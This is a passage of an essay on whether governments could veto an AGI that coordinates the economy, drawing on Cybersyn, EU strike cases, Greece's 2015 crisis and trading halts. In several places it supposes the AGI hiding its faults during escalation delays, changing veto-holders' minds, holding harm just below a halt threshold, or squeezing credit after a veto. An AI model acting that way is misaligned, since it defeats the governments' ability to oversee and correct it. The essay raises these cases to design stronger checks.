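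A faster computer doesn't gain access to tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to state it. An AGI might get further, because it could run a copy of itself in every plant, with cameras and sensors, and make decisions on the spot. That would answer much of Hayek's objection about delay. It would help less with replacing the judgment of the cotton buyers in Asimov's story, who grade a tuft by its feel, or with planning for consumers who don't know what they want until they see it.

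Governments have a version of this problem too. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, applies Hayek to software teams and argues that nothing like a price system gathers ethically relevant knowledge. His example is a programmer who knows that a cache keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it, but sees only a technical trade-off. A nurse who knows what a factory closure will do to her clinic is in a similar position. Ministers would need her knowledge to veto a plan over its social effects, and they won't get it from shadow prices.

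A planner also needs honest reports. A plant manager who expects cuts will overstate what the plant needs, and a faster computer won't correct the false figure. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) simulated 1,500 claimants who exaggerated their needs by between 15% and 140%. Audits caught 91% of them, and the claimants on average ended up worse off than if they had told the truth. He points out that this result was nearly guaranteed, since the formula punished large gaps between claim and audit, nobody could corrupt the auditor, and everyone lied at once. He didn't test whether a single claimant could gain by a small lie while the others were honest.

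New products are the hardest case for any calculation, because there are no production or sales data for a good that doesn't exist yet. An AGI could presumably invent products, but it would still need to find out whether people wanted them. In a market, many firms test new products at their own expense, and some fail. A single planner would have to run all those trials itself and decide when to abandon the failures.

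### A simulated planner that won every time

The reporting test is part of a larger simulation that Fernández Salguero published in June 2026. He generated artificial economies with 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms, and ran three systems in each. The planner receives demand data with an average error of about 3%, solves Leontief's equation and prioritizes essential goods. In the market, firms respond to expected profit and prices adjust over ten rounds. A "meta-market" adds stronger hedging and smoother prices. A separate function scores each outcome on eleven kinds of loss, including shortages, inequality, corruption and violations of rights, under 25 sets of weights.

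The planner outperformed both the market and the meta-market in every test. Its mean loss over ten worlds was 0.10, against 0.31 for the market and 0.27 for the meta-market, and five further worlds gave nearly the same figures. In a simulated fuel crisis, 8% of essential demand went unmet under the planner and 78% under the market. An automated adversarial search found no conditions in which the planner did worse than the alternatives, although in a supply crunch, under the least favourable weights, its loss came within 5% of the meta-market's.

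Fernández Salguero then explains why this result isn't evidence for planning. The program assigns 140 firms at random to 150 sectors, which leaves about 59 sectors empty (61 in the world he checked), and firms can't move into them. The planner covers every sector automatically. It also uses the production matrix, which the firms never do, and has a built-in rule that raises essential supply to 94% of demand, which helps its score because essential shortages are one of the judge's measures. The judge compares the planner's total output with consumer demand, so steel used to make lorries counts as steel delivered to consumers. The planner won in 100 more worlds he ran, but those runs don't remove the bias because it is present in every world.

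His most important admission for the veto question is that the program fixes the planner's violations of rights at zero, so the loss that a government's veto would mainly exist to prevent can't happen in this model. Despite the paper's title, he also doesn't test polycentric planning, in which regions and sectors share authority with the centre. Regions supply information but make no decisions and can't appeal against a target. The simulation therefore doesn't show how well a planner performs when somebody can overrule it.

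### Project Cybersyn

Chile tried a more modest kind of planning with real factories. After Salvador Allende's government took over much of the country's industry, officials at the state development corporation invited the British management theorist Stafford Beer to design a system for running it. They worked on the system, called Project Cybersyn, from 1971 until the military coup of September 1973.

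Cybersyn relied on telex machines, which send typed messages over wires. Each day, staff in nationalised plants telexed a few figures, such as output, raw material stocks and absences, to Santiago. Operators there entered them into a mainframe computer.

A statistical program then filtered the figures so that officials would only have to read the exceptions. It compared each figure with the recent pattern for that plant and estimated whether a change was noise, a one-off jump or the start of a trend. In an invented example, if a mill normally burned between 97 and 103 tonnes of coal a day, a reading of 102 would produce no message, but successive readings of 104, 107 and 111 would.

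When the program found an exception, it alerted the plant's manager first. If the manager didn't fix the fault within a set time, the alert went up a level, and later to the level above that. Beer wanted to protect factories from constant interference by the centre while making sure the centre heard about anything they couldn't handle.

This is a sensible answer to the problem of ten million decisions a day, but how well it works depends on who sets the thresholds and delays. If a plant has three days to fix a fault and the damage becomes irreversible after two, the ministry will hear about it a day too late, even though every part of the system worked as designed. In Chile, the manager who got the first warning was a person the ministry could telephone. In an economy run by one AGI, the AGI would manage the plant itself, so the same rule would give it time to correct its own faults, or hide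 them, before any government heard. Cybersyn's design would help governments know and decide in time only if they owned the filter and set the delays.

The network's main test came in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike to protest against the government, and shopkeepers and professionals joined them. Chile depended on road transport, so the strike threatened supplies of food and fuel. Officials used the telex machines day and night to find out which roads were open and where trucks, fuel and goods were, and they directed the drivers who were still willing to work. This kept some supplies moving. The statistical filter had little to do with it, since people were just sending each other messages quickly. The network did not end the strike, which stopped in early November after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet.

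The truck owners were attempting a kind of veto by withdrawing a service the economy couldn't do without. Good communications and a small reserve of willing drivers weakened the strike. A coordinating system with far better communications and automated trucks could work around a human stoppage even more easily, so governments shouldn't count on strikes or closed ports to enforce a veto.

Cybersyn collected figures from plants in part of Chile's nationalised sector, and the figures often arrived late. It didn't plan the economy. It set no prices, chose no investments and sent no automatic orders to machines. The team built an operations room, but no government ever ran the economy from it. Samothrakis calls the project partly operational and notes that the new regime hastily dismantled it. Fernández Salguero values it as a feedback system in which people still made the decisions, not as proof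 that anyone could optimise a national economy from the centre. Cybersyn is a limited analogy for an AGI running the economy, because Chilean officials could ignore it at any time and the factories would keep running.

### Welfare theorems for an economy with AGI

Economists also have a formal argument for letting one mechanism handle production while governments handle fairness. According to the First Welfare Theorem, a competitive market under strong assumptions reaches a Pareto efficient outcome, meaning that nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. According to the Second Welfare Theorem, under further assumptions, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then leaving the market alone. In two papers, Elija Perrier of the University of Technology Sydney examines how these theorems change when AGI systems take part in the economy.

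Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, shows that the First Theorem still holds if seven conditions are met. Most extend the theorem's usual conditions, but some concern AI directly. An AI system that chooses on a person's behalf must follow that person's preferences, or prices must account for any difference. No system may reshape people's beliefs or preferences without compensation or regulation, and buyers must be able to verify what they are getting. If a condition fails, the market may still be efficient, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

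He also gives a bound on what a principal can lose by delegating to an AI. If the delegate's valuation of every option is within 5 points of its principal's, and both use the same scale, the principal loses at most 10 points by letting it choose. A coordinating system is a delegate for the whole population, so in principle the bound could limit the harm it does. But applying the bound requires knowing how far the system's valuations are from the population's, which nobody can yet measure.

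His paper on the Second Theorem, Perrier (2026), also titled *Post-AGI Economies*, bears more closely on the veto. He calls an economy superintelligent if, on some class of tasks such as verification or enforcement, an AI's capacity exceeds that of the governing institutions by more than a set multiple. He then lists seven conditions that the standard proof needs in such an economy. One is that the institutions can tell the intended outcome from an imitation that produces the same market data. A superintelligent economy can meet this condition only if the institutions can check the AI's results without relying on the tasks at which it outclasses them, which seems unlikely.

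The proof also requires that no agent change what people want after the government redistributes wealth and before they trade, because it relies on the preferences they had when the government announced its scheme. A veto with a 72-hour window has the same weakness, since a system that could change the veto-holders' minds in that time could avoid a veto without changing its plan.

Perrier also allows for rights that no quantity of goods can replace. If the cap on A protects such a right, the government can't decide whether to keep the cap by weighing it against its cost of 10, even when that figure is accurate.

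These results are limited in scope. Perrier shows that his conditions are necessary for one standard method of proof, but he doesn't rule out other methods. His verification condition follows almost directly from his definition, which requires the outcome to be verifiable. Both papers describe markets with many participants, and the First Theorem requires all of them to take prices as given. A single system that plans everything sets the prices itself, so the theorem doesn't apply to its results.

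The Second Theorem still matters because it is the best theoretical case for this arrangement's separation of production from social policy. Perrier concludes that the two separate cleanly only where his conditions hold. Elsewhere, a government that wanted a fairer outcome would have to examine how the economy produces its results, including the decisions the government has handed to the coordinating system.

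## Splitting economic from social policy: the European Union and Greece in 2015

Perrier's conditions are theoretical, but European governments have separated economic from social policy in a similar way since the late 1950s. The members of the European Union (EU), now 27, set the rules of their common market jointly, and each keeps most of its own law on pay, strikes, pensions, schools and hospitals. The EU has no machine planning production, and its firms decide for themselves what to make, but it is still the closest real case to an arrangement in which governments keep only social regulation.

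### How market law reached social law

The European Commission proposes EU laws, and ministers from the national governments adopt them in the Council, usually together with the European Parliament. The European Court of Justice decides what the treaties mean. In *The asymmetry of European integration*, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (2009) argues that the Court has made it far easier for market rules to override social ones than the reverse.

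In his account, the division held for about two decades. Every government had to agree before a European law could remove a trade barrier, so each could block further removals before free trade damaged its pensions or labour law. The Court's rulings then changed how the treaty worked, though its text stayed the same. It held in 1963 that people and firms could enforce the treaty against governments in national courts, and in 1964 that European law overrides national law. In *Dassonville* (1974) it defined a barrier to trade as any trading rule capable of hindering trade between members "directly or indirectly, actually or potentially".

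Nearly any rule about goods fits that definition, so the Court needed exceptions, which it set out in *Cassis* (1979). A German law required liqueurs to have a minimum alcohol content, which kept out a French blackcurrant liqueur. Germany defended the law as a health measure, but the Court held that it did nothing for health and that a label would protect consumers just as well. Since then, a government whose rule might hinder trade has had to show that the rule serves a purpose the Court accepts, that it works, and that nothing less restrictive would do. If the government can't show this, it must admit goods that comply with another member's law, even if its own producers must still follow the stricter rule.

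*Cassis* also made a national veto less useful. Previously, a country could keep its own rule by blocking a European law, but afterwards it might still have to admit goods made under other countries' rules. Scharpf thinks this helps to explain why governments agreed in 1986 to give up unanimity for most laws on the common market.

He gives two reasons why governments can't easily push back. First, a national parliament can correct its own courts' reading of a statute with a simple majority, but correcting the Court's reading of a treaty takes an amendment that every member ratifies. Second, the Court can strike down a national rule but can't write a European one to replace it. That takes legislation, and countries with light regulation have no reason to vote for it because they lose little when the Court strikes rules down. The cases that reach the Court are also skewed, because firms that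 want to cross borders sue, while people who benefit from the existing rules usually have nothing to sue about.

Governments had tried to protect some subjects in the treaty by ruling out EU legislation on pay, strikes and lockouts, and by placing similar limits on education and health care. Those exclusions restrain EU lawmakers, but not the Court when it applies market freedoms already in the treaty.

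Other scholars give political explanations for the same history. Andrew Moravcsik attributes it to the economic interests of the larger governments, and Nicolas Jabko to the Commission's success in winning support for "the market idea" from people who wanted different things from it. If either is right, governments chose this outcome and could choose differently. Scharpf accepts that both played a part, but argues that the Court's decisions had already weakened the position of anyone who wanted to refuse, which is why no small country used its veto while unanimity still applied.

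Scharpf concedes that the record is also less one-sided than "lopsided" suggests. EU law sets demanding standards for safety at work, consumer protection and the environment. In those fields the Court tended to accept strict national rules, so strict countries could keep theirs and refuse any weaker European standard. The Court has also extended equal pay for women and let Germany reserve the ownership of pharmacies for pharmacists. Scharpf attributes the pharmacy ruling and a few others like it to the Court's discretion. That may be correct, but his theory is hard to test if unfavourable rulings count as the pattern and favourable ones as discretion. In *How To Create A Real European Social Market Economy* (Social Europe, 2015), Stefan Collignon says that the EU is not averse to social welfare and that differences between countries hold back a common social policy. His explanation is close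 to part of Scharpf's but puts less of the blame on judges.

### A ferry and a school

The European Court of Justice's *International Transport Workers' Federation and Finnish Seamen's Union v Viking Line ABP* (*Viking*, 2007) arose from a dispute over the *Rosella*, a Finnish ferry that sailed between Helsinki and Tallinn. The ferry was losing money because its Estonian competitors paid their crews less. In October 2003 its owner, Viking Line, decided to register it in Estonia or Norway so that it could negotiate cheaper terms with a union there. The Finnish Seamen's Union objected. The International Transport Workers' Federation, to which it belonged, told its 600 member unions in 140 countries not to negotiate with Viking, and the Finnish union gave notice of a strike. On 2 December the company gave in and promised not to begin changing the ship's flag before 28 February 2005.

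That was an effective veto for a while. Finnish law required Viking to give notice, so the union learned of the plan in advance, and the union could stop the ship. But Estonia joined the EU on 1 May 2004, and that August Viking sued in London, where the federation has its headquarters. Viking claimed that the unions were violating its freedom to establish itself in another member state.

Denmark's government argued that the treaty put strikes outside the EU's powers. The Court replied that governments may write their own strike laws but must comply with EU law in doing so. It recognised the right to strike as a fundamental right, but held that this strike restricted Viking's freedom and so needed a justification. The English court would have to decide whether jobs or working conditions were under serious threat, whether the union had less restrictive options, and whether it had tried them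 first.

The Court said that the EU has a social purpose as well as an economic one, that the two need balancing, and that the English court should decide the outcome. But it required the union to show that it needed to strike, without requiring Viking to show that it needed to change its ship's flag.

Viking had also promised that nobody would lose their job. The Court said that if this promise was as binding as a collective agreement, and protected the crew's conditions, the strike could no longer count as protecting workers. A coordinating system could use the same method against a government's objection, by guaranteeing that the specific harm named in the objection won't happen and carrying on with the rest of the plan.

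The second judgment came a week later. A Latvian company, Laval, had posted workers to Sweden to renovate a school in Vaxholm, according to FRA's *CJEU*, a summary by the EU's agency for fundamental rights. The Swedish builders' union tried to negotiate their pay, and when the talks failed it blockaded the site. The Court held that the blockade was an unjustified restriction on the freedom to provide services. Swedish unions and employers have set wages between themselves since the 1930s, without a legal minimum wage. Scharpf points out that Sweden would have needed a minimum-wage law to comply with the judgment. Such a law would have been unremarkable in most EU countries, but in Sweden it would have interfered with the bargaining system.

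While the case was pending, Brightmine's *Sweden/EU* (2007) reported that Latvia and other new members regarded the union's action as protectionism against cheaper competitors. This is a serious reply to Scharpf, because a rule that protects builders in Vaxholm can take work from builders in Riga, and Latvians have no vote in Sweden. In a world economy, nearly every strong social rule would have effects like this, so somebody would have to judge between countries. Scharpf's complaint still applies to how they judge, because a judge who starts by presuming that work should move between countries will reach different results from one who presumes that the local rule should stand.

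### Nineteen votes against Monti II

In March 2012 the Commission proposed a regulation to settle the argument, known as Monti II after the former commissioner Mario Monti, whose 2010 report had influenced it. It stated that neither the market freedoms nor the right to strike took priority, and that each must respect the other. Marco Goldoni (2014) explains in *The Early Warning System and the Monti II Regulation* that this didn't reassure its critics because the proposal would have written the Court's test into legislation, and in some countries that test protected strikers less than national law did.

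National parliaments responded with the "yellow card", a procedure from the Lisbon Treaty. Each country has two votes, split evenly between the chambers if its parliament has two. A chamber has eight weeks to object that a proposal breaches subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where its members can't achieve the aim well enough themselves. The EU's 27 members had 54 votes in total, and objections worth a third of them, 18, obliged the Commission to review its proposal.

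The objectors reached 19 votes. Seven single-chamber parliaments (Denmark, Finland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Sweden) cast 14, and one chamber each in Belgium, France, the Netherlands, Poland and the United Kingdom cast the other five. If any one of the seven had missed the deadline, the total would have been 17 and the objection would have failed. They finished only hours before the deadline, according to LSE's *The story of the first yellow card* (2015).

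Ian Cooper (2015), in *A yellow card for the striker*, reconstructed how national parliaments came to object to Monti II and found that one had taken the initiative and the others had coordinated extensively. Parliaments seldom managed anything similar. The European Commission's *Annual Report 2012 on Subsidiarity and Proportionality* (2013) lists objections to more than 30 proposals, and none except Monti II drew more than five that year.

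The Committee of the Regions' *Early Warning System* (2012) explains that a yellow card isn't a veto, because the Commission may keep, amend or withdraw the proposal as long as it gives reasons. The Commission rejected the parliaments' claim that Monti II breached subsidiarity. It withdrew the proposal in September 2012 anyway, because it expected too little support in the Council and the European Parliament.

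Observers disagreed about who deserved credit for the withdrawal. Benjamin Fox, in *EU anti-strike rules sink as parliaments wield Lisbon powers*, presented it as the parliaments' achievement. But the Commission had used a legal basis that required every government's consent, so any one government could have stopped Monti II alone. Agence Europe's *Monti II regulation Commission backpedals* names Poland, the United Kingdom, the Czech Republic and Estonia among those that had told the Commission they were opposed. The parliaments probably hastened the withdrawal and made it more public, but it's hard to show that they caused it. When they reached the threshold again in 2013 and 2016, the Commission kept both proposals. At the end of 2024, a conference of parliamentary committees asked for changes to the threshold, and the Commission answered that it should not be lowered, according to Agence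 Europe's *Lowering 'yellow card' threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change*.

The parliaments defeated a text that would have codified the rule they disliked, but *Viking* and *Laval* remained law throughout. Five of the parliaments had protested that the treaty keeps strikes out of the EU's powers, and the Commission answered by citing the Court's rulings that this exclusion doesn't exempt strikes from EU law.

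Governments that could block only the coordinating system's new decisions would have the same trouble with anything already in its plan. They would need the power of redirection to change that, and they would also need time. Europe's parliaments used nearly all of their eight weeks, almost 19 times as long as a 72-hour review window.

### Greece, June and July 2015

In the strike cases, a market rule reached into social law. In Greece in 2015, a government tried to refuse economic terms altogether.

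Greece uses the euro, so its government can't create the money it spends. From 2010 it borrowed from other euro countries and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), on terms that included pension cuts and changes to labour law. In January 2015 Greeks elected a government under Alexis Tsipras, who had promised to end those terms. The lending programme was due to expire on 30 June.

Meanwhile people were withdrawing their savings from Greek banks. The Bank of Greece, the country's central bank, lent the banks the cash they needed through emergency liquidity assistance (ELA). The European Central Bank (ECB) capped the total and had been raising the cap as withdrawals continued.

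Talks with the lenders broke down in the last week of June, and on the night of 26 June Tsipras announced a referendum on their terms. On 28 June the ECB kept the ceiling on emergency lending to Greek banks at its level of two days earlier, as it announced in *ELA to Greek banks maintained at its current level* (2015). The Greek broadcaster Skai pointed out in *Παράταση 48 ωρών στον ELA χωρίς αύξηση του ορίου ρευστότητας* (2015) that a constant ceiling squeezed the banks because withdrawals were rising.

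The government closed the banks from 29 June and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day per card so that the banks' cash would last longer. Suppose the banks had €2 billion in cash left and customers were withdrawing €1 billion a day. The cash would last two days. With the limit, five million cardholders could withdraw at most €300 million a day, and the cash would last nearly a week. On 30 June the programme expired, and Greece missed a payment to the IMF.

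On 5 July about 61% of voters rejected the terms. The next day the ECB again kept the ceiling unchanged. The euro countries' leaders met on 7 July, and according to their Euro Summit statement, Tsipras had committed to request a new programme with "strict policy conditionality". He had two days to send detailed proposals. On the morning of 13 July, after all-night talks, he accepted terms that many Greeks considered harsher than the ones they had voted down.

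The Euro Summit (2015) statement of that agreement is dated the previous day and begins with the need to rebuild trust with the Greek authorities. Greece had to raise sales taxes and start changing pensions within three days. It also had to review collective bargaining and the rules on strikes, and it agreed to clear draft laws in the relevant areas with the lenders' institutions before showing them to its own parliament or public. The lenders, who correspond to the economic side of the split, could therefore approve social regulation in advance, which is close to the reverse of a government's veto.

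The 61% vote in the referendum may have won Greece two small gains. Under the finance ministers' draft from the afternoon of 12 July (Eurogroup, 2015), the IMF was expected to stay fully involved, while under the final version Greece would request IMF support from March 2016 (The Irish Times, *Greece deal*, 2015). The leaders also dropped the draft's mention of a possible "time-out" from the euro. In *July 12*, Yanis Varoufakis (2015) published the leaders' statement with bitter translations in brackets. Where the leaders wanted the Greek authorities to take "ownership" of the programme, he wrote that the government had to sign a declaration that it had defected to its creditors' logic.

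### Why the refusal didn't hold

Nobody disputed that Greece was entitled to refuse. Its voters knew roughly what the lenders wanted, decided within nine days, and rejected it by a clear majority. But a refusal can only stop others from acting, and Greece needed them to keep lending to its government and supplying cash to its banks, which no Greek vote could oblige them to do. Banks were shut, importers couldn't pay foreign suppliers normally, and each further week would have done more economic damage than the last. Greece met four of the five conditions for an effective veto but lacked the ability to bear the cost of refusing.

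The government had a plan that might have reduced that cost. Varoufakis, who was finance minister until the day after the referendum, later disclosed that a small team had been preparing a parallel payment system. Every taxpayer would have an account on the tax office's website. When the state owed a firm money, it could credit the firm's account, and the firm could pay its taxes with the credit or transfer it to another taxpayer.

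Suppose the state owes a medical wholesaler €100,000 and pays in tax credits. The wholesaler uses €60,000 of them for its own taxes and pays a haulier with the other €40,000, which the haulier uses for tax. The credits settle these debts without a bank. But the wholesaler can't use them to buy insulin from a Danish manufacturer, because the manufacturer owes no tax in Greece. The state will also collect €100,000 less in euros when the credits are used for tax, and it needs euros to pay its foreign debts.

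The system could have kept part of the domestic economy moving for a while, but it couldn't have paid for imports, and the credits would probably have traded at a discount once people held more of them than they owed in tax. Tsipras never used it. The team was small, the work was far from finished, and launching the system could have looked like a first step out of the euro, which most Greeks told pollsters they wanted to keep. Varoufakis believed that a working alternative would have strengthened Greece in the negotiations. That is plausible, but this one was unfinished and the lenders could assess its weaknesses too, so it wasn't much of a threat.

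The ECB has a reasonable defence of its part in this. In *ELA to Greek banks maintained* (2015), which announced its decision of 6 July, it explained that banks could get emergency loans only against sufficient collateral, and that the condition of the Greek state affected what their collateral was worth. Much of that collateral consisted of assets linked to the government, which looked much riskier with no lending programme in place. The treaty also forbids the ECB to finance governments, and raising the ceiling might have come close to that. DW's *ECB maintains funding for Greek banks* (2015) described the decision of 28 June as a choice not to cut the lending, which the ECB could have done. The lenders also answered to their own voters, who had not held a referendum on giving Greece more money.

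The ECB's critics reply that this reasoning was circular. Greek assets were risky largely because the lenders had let the programme lapse, and the banks were short of cash largely because the ECB had stopped lending them more to cover withdrawals. The timing also mattered. Greeks spent the week before the vote queuing at cash machines because of a decision by officials they couldn't vote out, and people in the queues saw it as a demonstration of what would follow a No.

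Both accounts could be accurate. Even if the ECB applied its collateral rules in good faith, the effect on Greece's refusal would have been the same as if it had meant to punish the country. A coordinating system that allocates credit could have a similar effect without a policy of retaliating against vetoes. If it predicted that a country's output would fall after a veto, it would lend the country less, as a careful lender would.

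### What "social regulation only" would leave

Almost every social rule affects how resources are allocated. Raising the school-leaving age takes workers out of the labour market, and a right to parental leave changes how many people a factory needs. Under a test as broad as the one in *Dassonville*, a coordinating system could treat nearly all social law as interference with its plan.

In 2009, Germany's constitutional court tried to list areas that should stay national, including language, religion, education and family law. Scharpf doubts that even these can stay untouched once people can claim rights to free movement and equal treatment. He cites a European Court of Justice ruling that required Austria's universities to admit German students who hadn't qualified for medical school at home. A list of protected subjects wouldn't protect governments from an AGI any more than it did from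 the European Court, because the conflicts arise from a rule's effects on the economy, whatever subject it falls under.

A government would find it even harder to pass a test of necessity against an AGI than against a ferry company. A measure fails the test if a less restrictive one would achieve the same aim, and an AGI would be very good at finding alternatives. If a government caps the working week at 40 hours to prevent injuries, the system might design equipment that makes 46 hours just as safe, and the cap would then fail. The government's real aim might have been to have parents home in the evening, but it would have had to say so beforehand, and the system could look for a less restrictive way to achieve that too.

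Governments would keep only the right to write social rules. Someone else would decide which rules the economy can accommodate, and governments would bear any losses from refusing a plan. The planner itself would tell them how large those losses would be. Governments would be in a stronger position if people, instead of the system, decided whether a rule counts as social, and if the rule stood until the system proved serious harm to another country. The system could also be required to keep credit and supplies at their previous level for, say, six months after any veto, which would have mattered more to Greece than a larger majority.

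The EU is a poor model for an AGI in one important respect. People run its institutions, and governments appoint those people. Every member state nominates a judge and a commissioner, and the governor of the Bank of Greece sat on the ECB council that froze the ceiling on emergency lending to Greek banks. These officials can change their minds or lose their posts, and the Commission withdrew Monti II, its proposal on the right to strike, partly because it lacked the votes to pass. Governments can also amend the treaties if they all agree, or leave, as the United Kingdom did in 2020. An AGI that ran the world economy might not be subject to any of these checks, and a country that wanted to leave would have no outside economy to join.

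The Greek case also differs because Greece was asking for new loans, while a government that vetoes a factory closure may want only to keep the factory open. But the ECB had much less power over Greece than a coordinating system would have over any country. It controlled the supply of cash to Greek banks but didn't run the country's farms, ports or power stations, and tourists kept bringing in euros. The government still gave in 15 days after the ECB froze the banks' supply of cash.

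## Stopping automated systems: trading halts and large outages

Greece had the right to refuse but couldn't bear the consequences. Stock exchanges, by contrast, regularly halt markets that run almost entirely on software, sometimes for a few seconds, and reopen them with little damage. The damage is small partly because nobody goes hungry while trading is stopped. Two software failures, in 2024 and 2025, better show what happens when everyday services stop.

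### Five seconds in May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell 5% to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the two federal market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The blog Can Turtles Fly reprinted their summary in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

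At 2:32 p.m., when investors were already nervous about Greek debt, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts using several programs and some manual trading.

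The program wrongly used trading volume to judge how much the market could absorb. It aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume, so if 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next. But high-speed traders were buying contracts and immediately reselling them to each other, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep the contracts. In one 14-second stretch, these traders traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

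The E-Mini's price fell about 3% in four minutes and another 1.7% in the next 15 seconds. By then the waiting buy orders were worth about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level. At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, more buyers had appeared. The price steadied and soon began to rise.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with the recovery. It had an interest in saying so, but slides that the SEC (2010) prepared later that month also date the start of the rebound to the pause. The pause gave everyone else time to place orders, but it didn't correct the fund's faulty program and stopped it for five seconds at most. The program went on selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising.

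It also covered only one contract, and trouble in individual shares was just starting. Many trading firms had systems that shut down automatically after a large price move so staff could check what was happening. Some staff suspected bad data, and others feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew from the market. With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny, while others changed hands at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier.

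Each firm had a good reason to pause, but together their pauses left the market without the buyers it needed. Governments that could each switch off the coordinating system inside their own borders might harm one another in the same way. A country that stopped its ports for safety would also stop its neighbours' imports.

### Seven, thirteen and twenty per cent

American exchanges already had a rule for halting the whole market in 2010, but it didn't take effect. It required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the Dow fell about 9%. Even a 10% fall wouldn't have triggered a halt, because that threshold stopped applying at 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the fund began to sell.

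Under a rule the exchanges agreed in 2012, trading in all American shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. A 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Neither 15-minute halt can happen more than once a day or after 3:25 p.m. A computer checks the index every second, and no official has to approve a halt.

The rule first halted trading in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The exchanges and their advisers from trading firms studied what happened in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

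| Date in March 2020 | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On 16 March, the halt began one second after the market opened. Each of the four halts covered more than 9,000 securities, and every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the halt ending. Prices fell further after each halt, which is unsurprising because a 15-minute pause could not change the course of the pandemic. The group judged the halts a success because trading was calmer afterwards.

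Staff at the Chicago exchange manually stopped trading in related futures when they heard about each halt on a conference call. This took them about a minute, and some 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime.

### Whether a nearby threshold speeds up selling

A publicly known threshold could make a fall worse. An investor who expects trading to halt after a 7% fall may sell at 6% to avoid being stuck with her shares, and her selling brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect, and they disagree about whether it happens in practice.

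*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model of a market that has a trading halt with the same market without one. With the halt, prices swung more widely as they approached the threshold, further falls became more likely, and trading increased. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the researchers found the same pattern in E-Mini trades from 2013 to 2020. The trading data isolate the halt's effect less cleanly than the model does, because a market near its threshold has just fallen a long way, and large falls are turbulent even without a halt.

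The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. On 11 March 2020 the index fell 6.07% and turned back before reaching 7%, and on 16 March it stopped short of 13%. These are only two cases, and the exchanges were assessing their own rule. Researchers at WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, found that people held back instead of rushing to sell just before the four halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found wider price swings immediately after trading reopened from the same halts, but also more buying of the shares that had fallen most.

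The evidence against tight thresholds is stronger. In January 2016, China introduced a trading halt with a 5% threshold. The rule stopped trading on two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it. Hui Chen, a co-author of the model, told Vereckey that a volatile market needs a wider band, because a tight one interrupts normal trading after fairly modest news.

South Korea, where the first threshold is 8%, may now have a similar problem. Trading on the country's main share index had halted 12 times in its history by 7 July 2026, six of them that year (India Infoline, *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker*, 2026). It halted twice more by 29 July (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026) and again on 15 October (Silva, *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading*, 2026). But 2026 was an unusually volatile year for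 technology shares, so the number of halts doesn't prove that 8% is too low.

An economy run by one AGI could have its own magnet effect. If people knew that food deliveries would stop once some measure of harm reached 7%, they would start stocking up at 5%, and the resulting shortages could push the measure up to 7%. The AGI would also know the threshold, and could avoid a halt by holding the measured harm at 6.9% indefinitely. Governments would therefore need the power to order a halt by hand below the threshold.

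### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, had no automatic way to stop the program that failed on 1 August 2012 (SEC, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

Knight had written new code for eight servers that sent customers' orders to exchanges. A technician copied it to only seven of them, and nobody checked his work. The eighth server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program had once counted the shares it bought or sold so that it would stop when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere and didn't retest the program. The new code reused the signal that had once switched the old program on.

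When the market opened, the eighth server received 212 small customer orders carrying that signal and began sending orders to exchanges without recording that the customer orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it didn't own. The company lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the program ran.

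Starting at 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the old program, but these weren't formal alerts and staff didn't generally read them. After the market opened, senior employees saw a huge position building up in one account. Their monitoring tool didn't show the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy. While the orders continued, engineers tried to find the fault. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old program on those as well.

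Knight presumably had the physical capacity to disconnect its servers in the first minute. But it had no instructions telling staff when to do so, and they kept looking for the cause instead. That is a natural reaction when a shutdown would also interrupt legitimate business.

An automatic limit would have stopped the program far sooner. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. The program built up $6.65 billion in unwanted positions in 2,700 seconds, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a connected limit would have stopped it in the first second.

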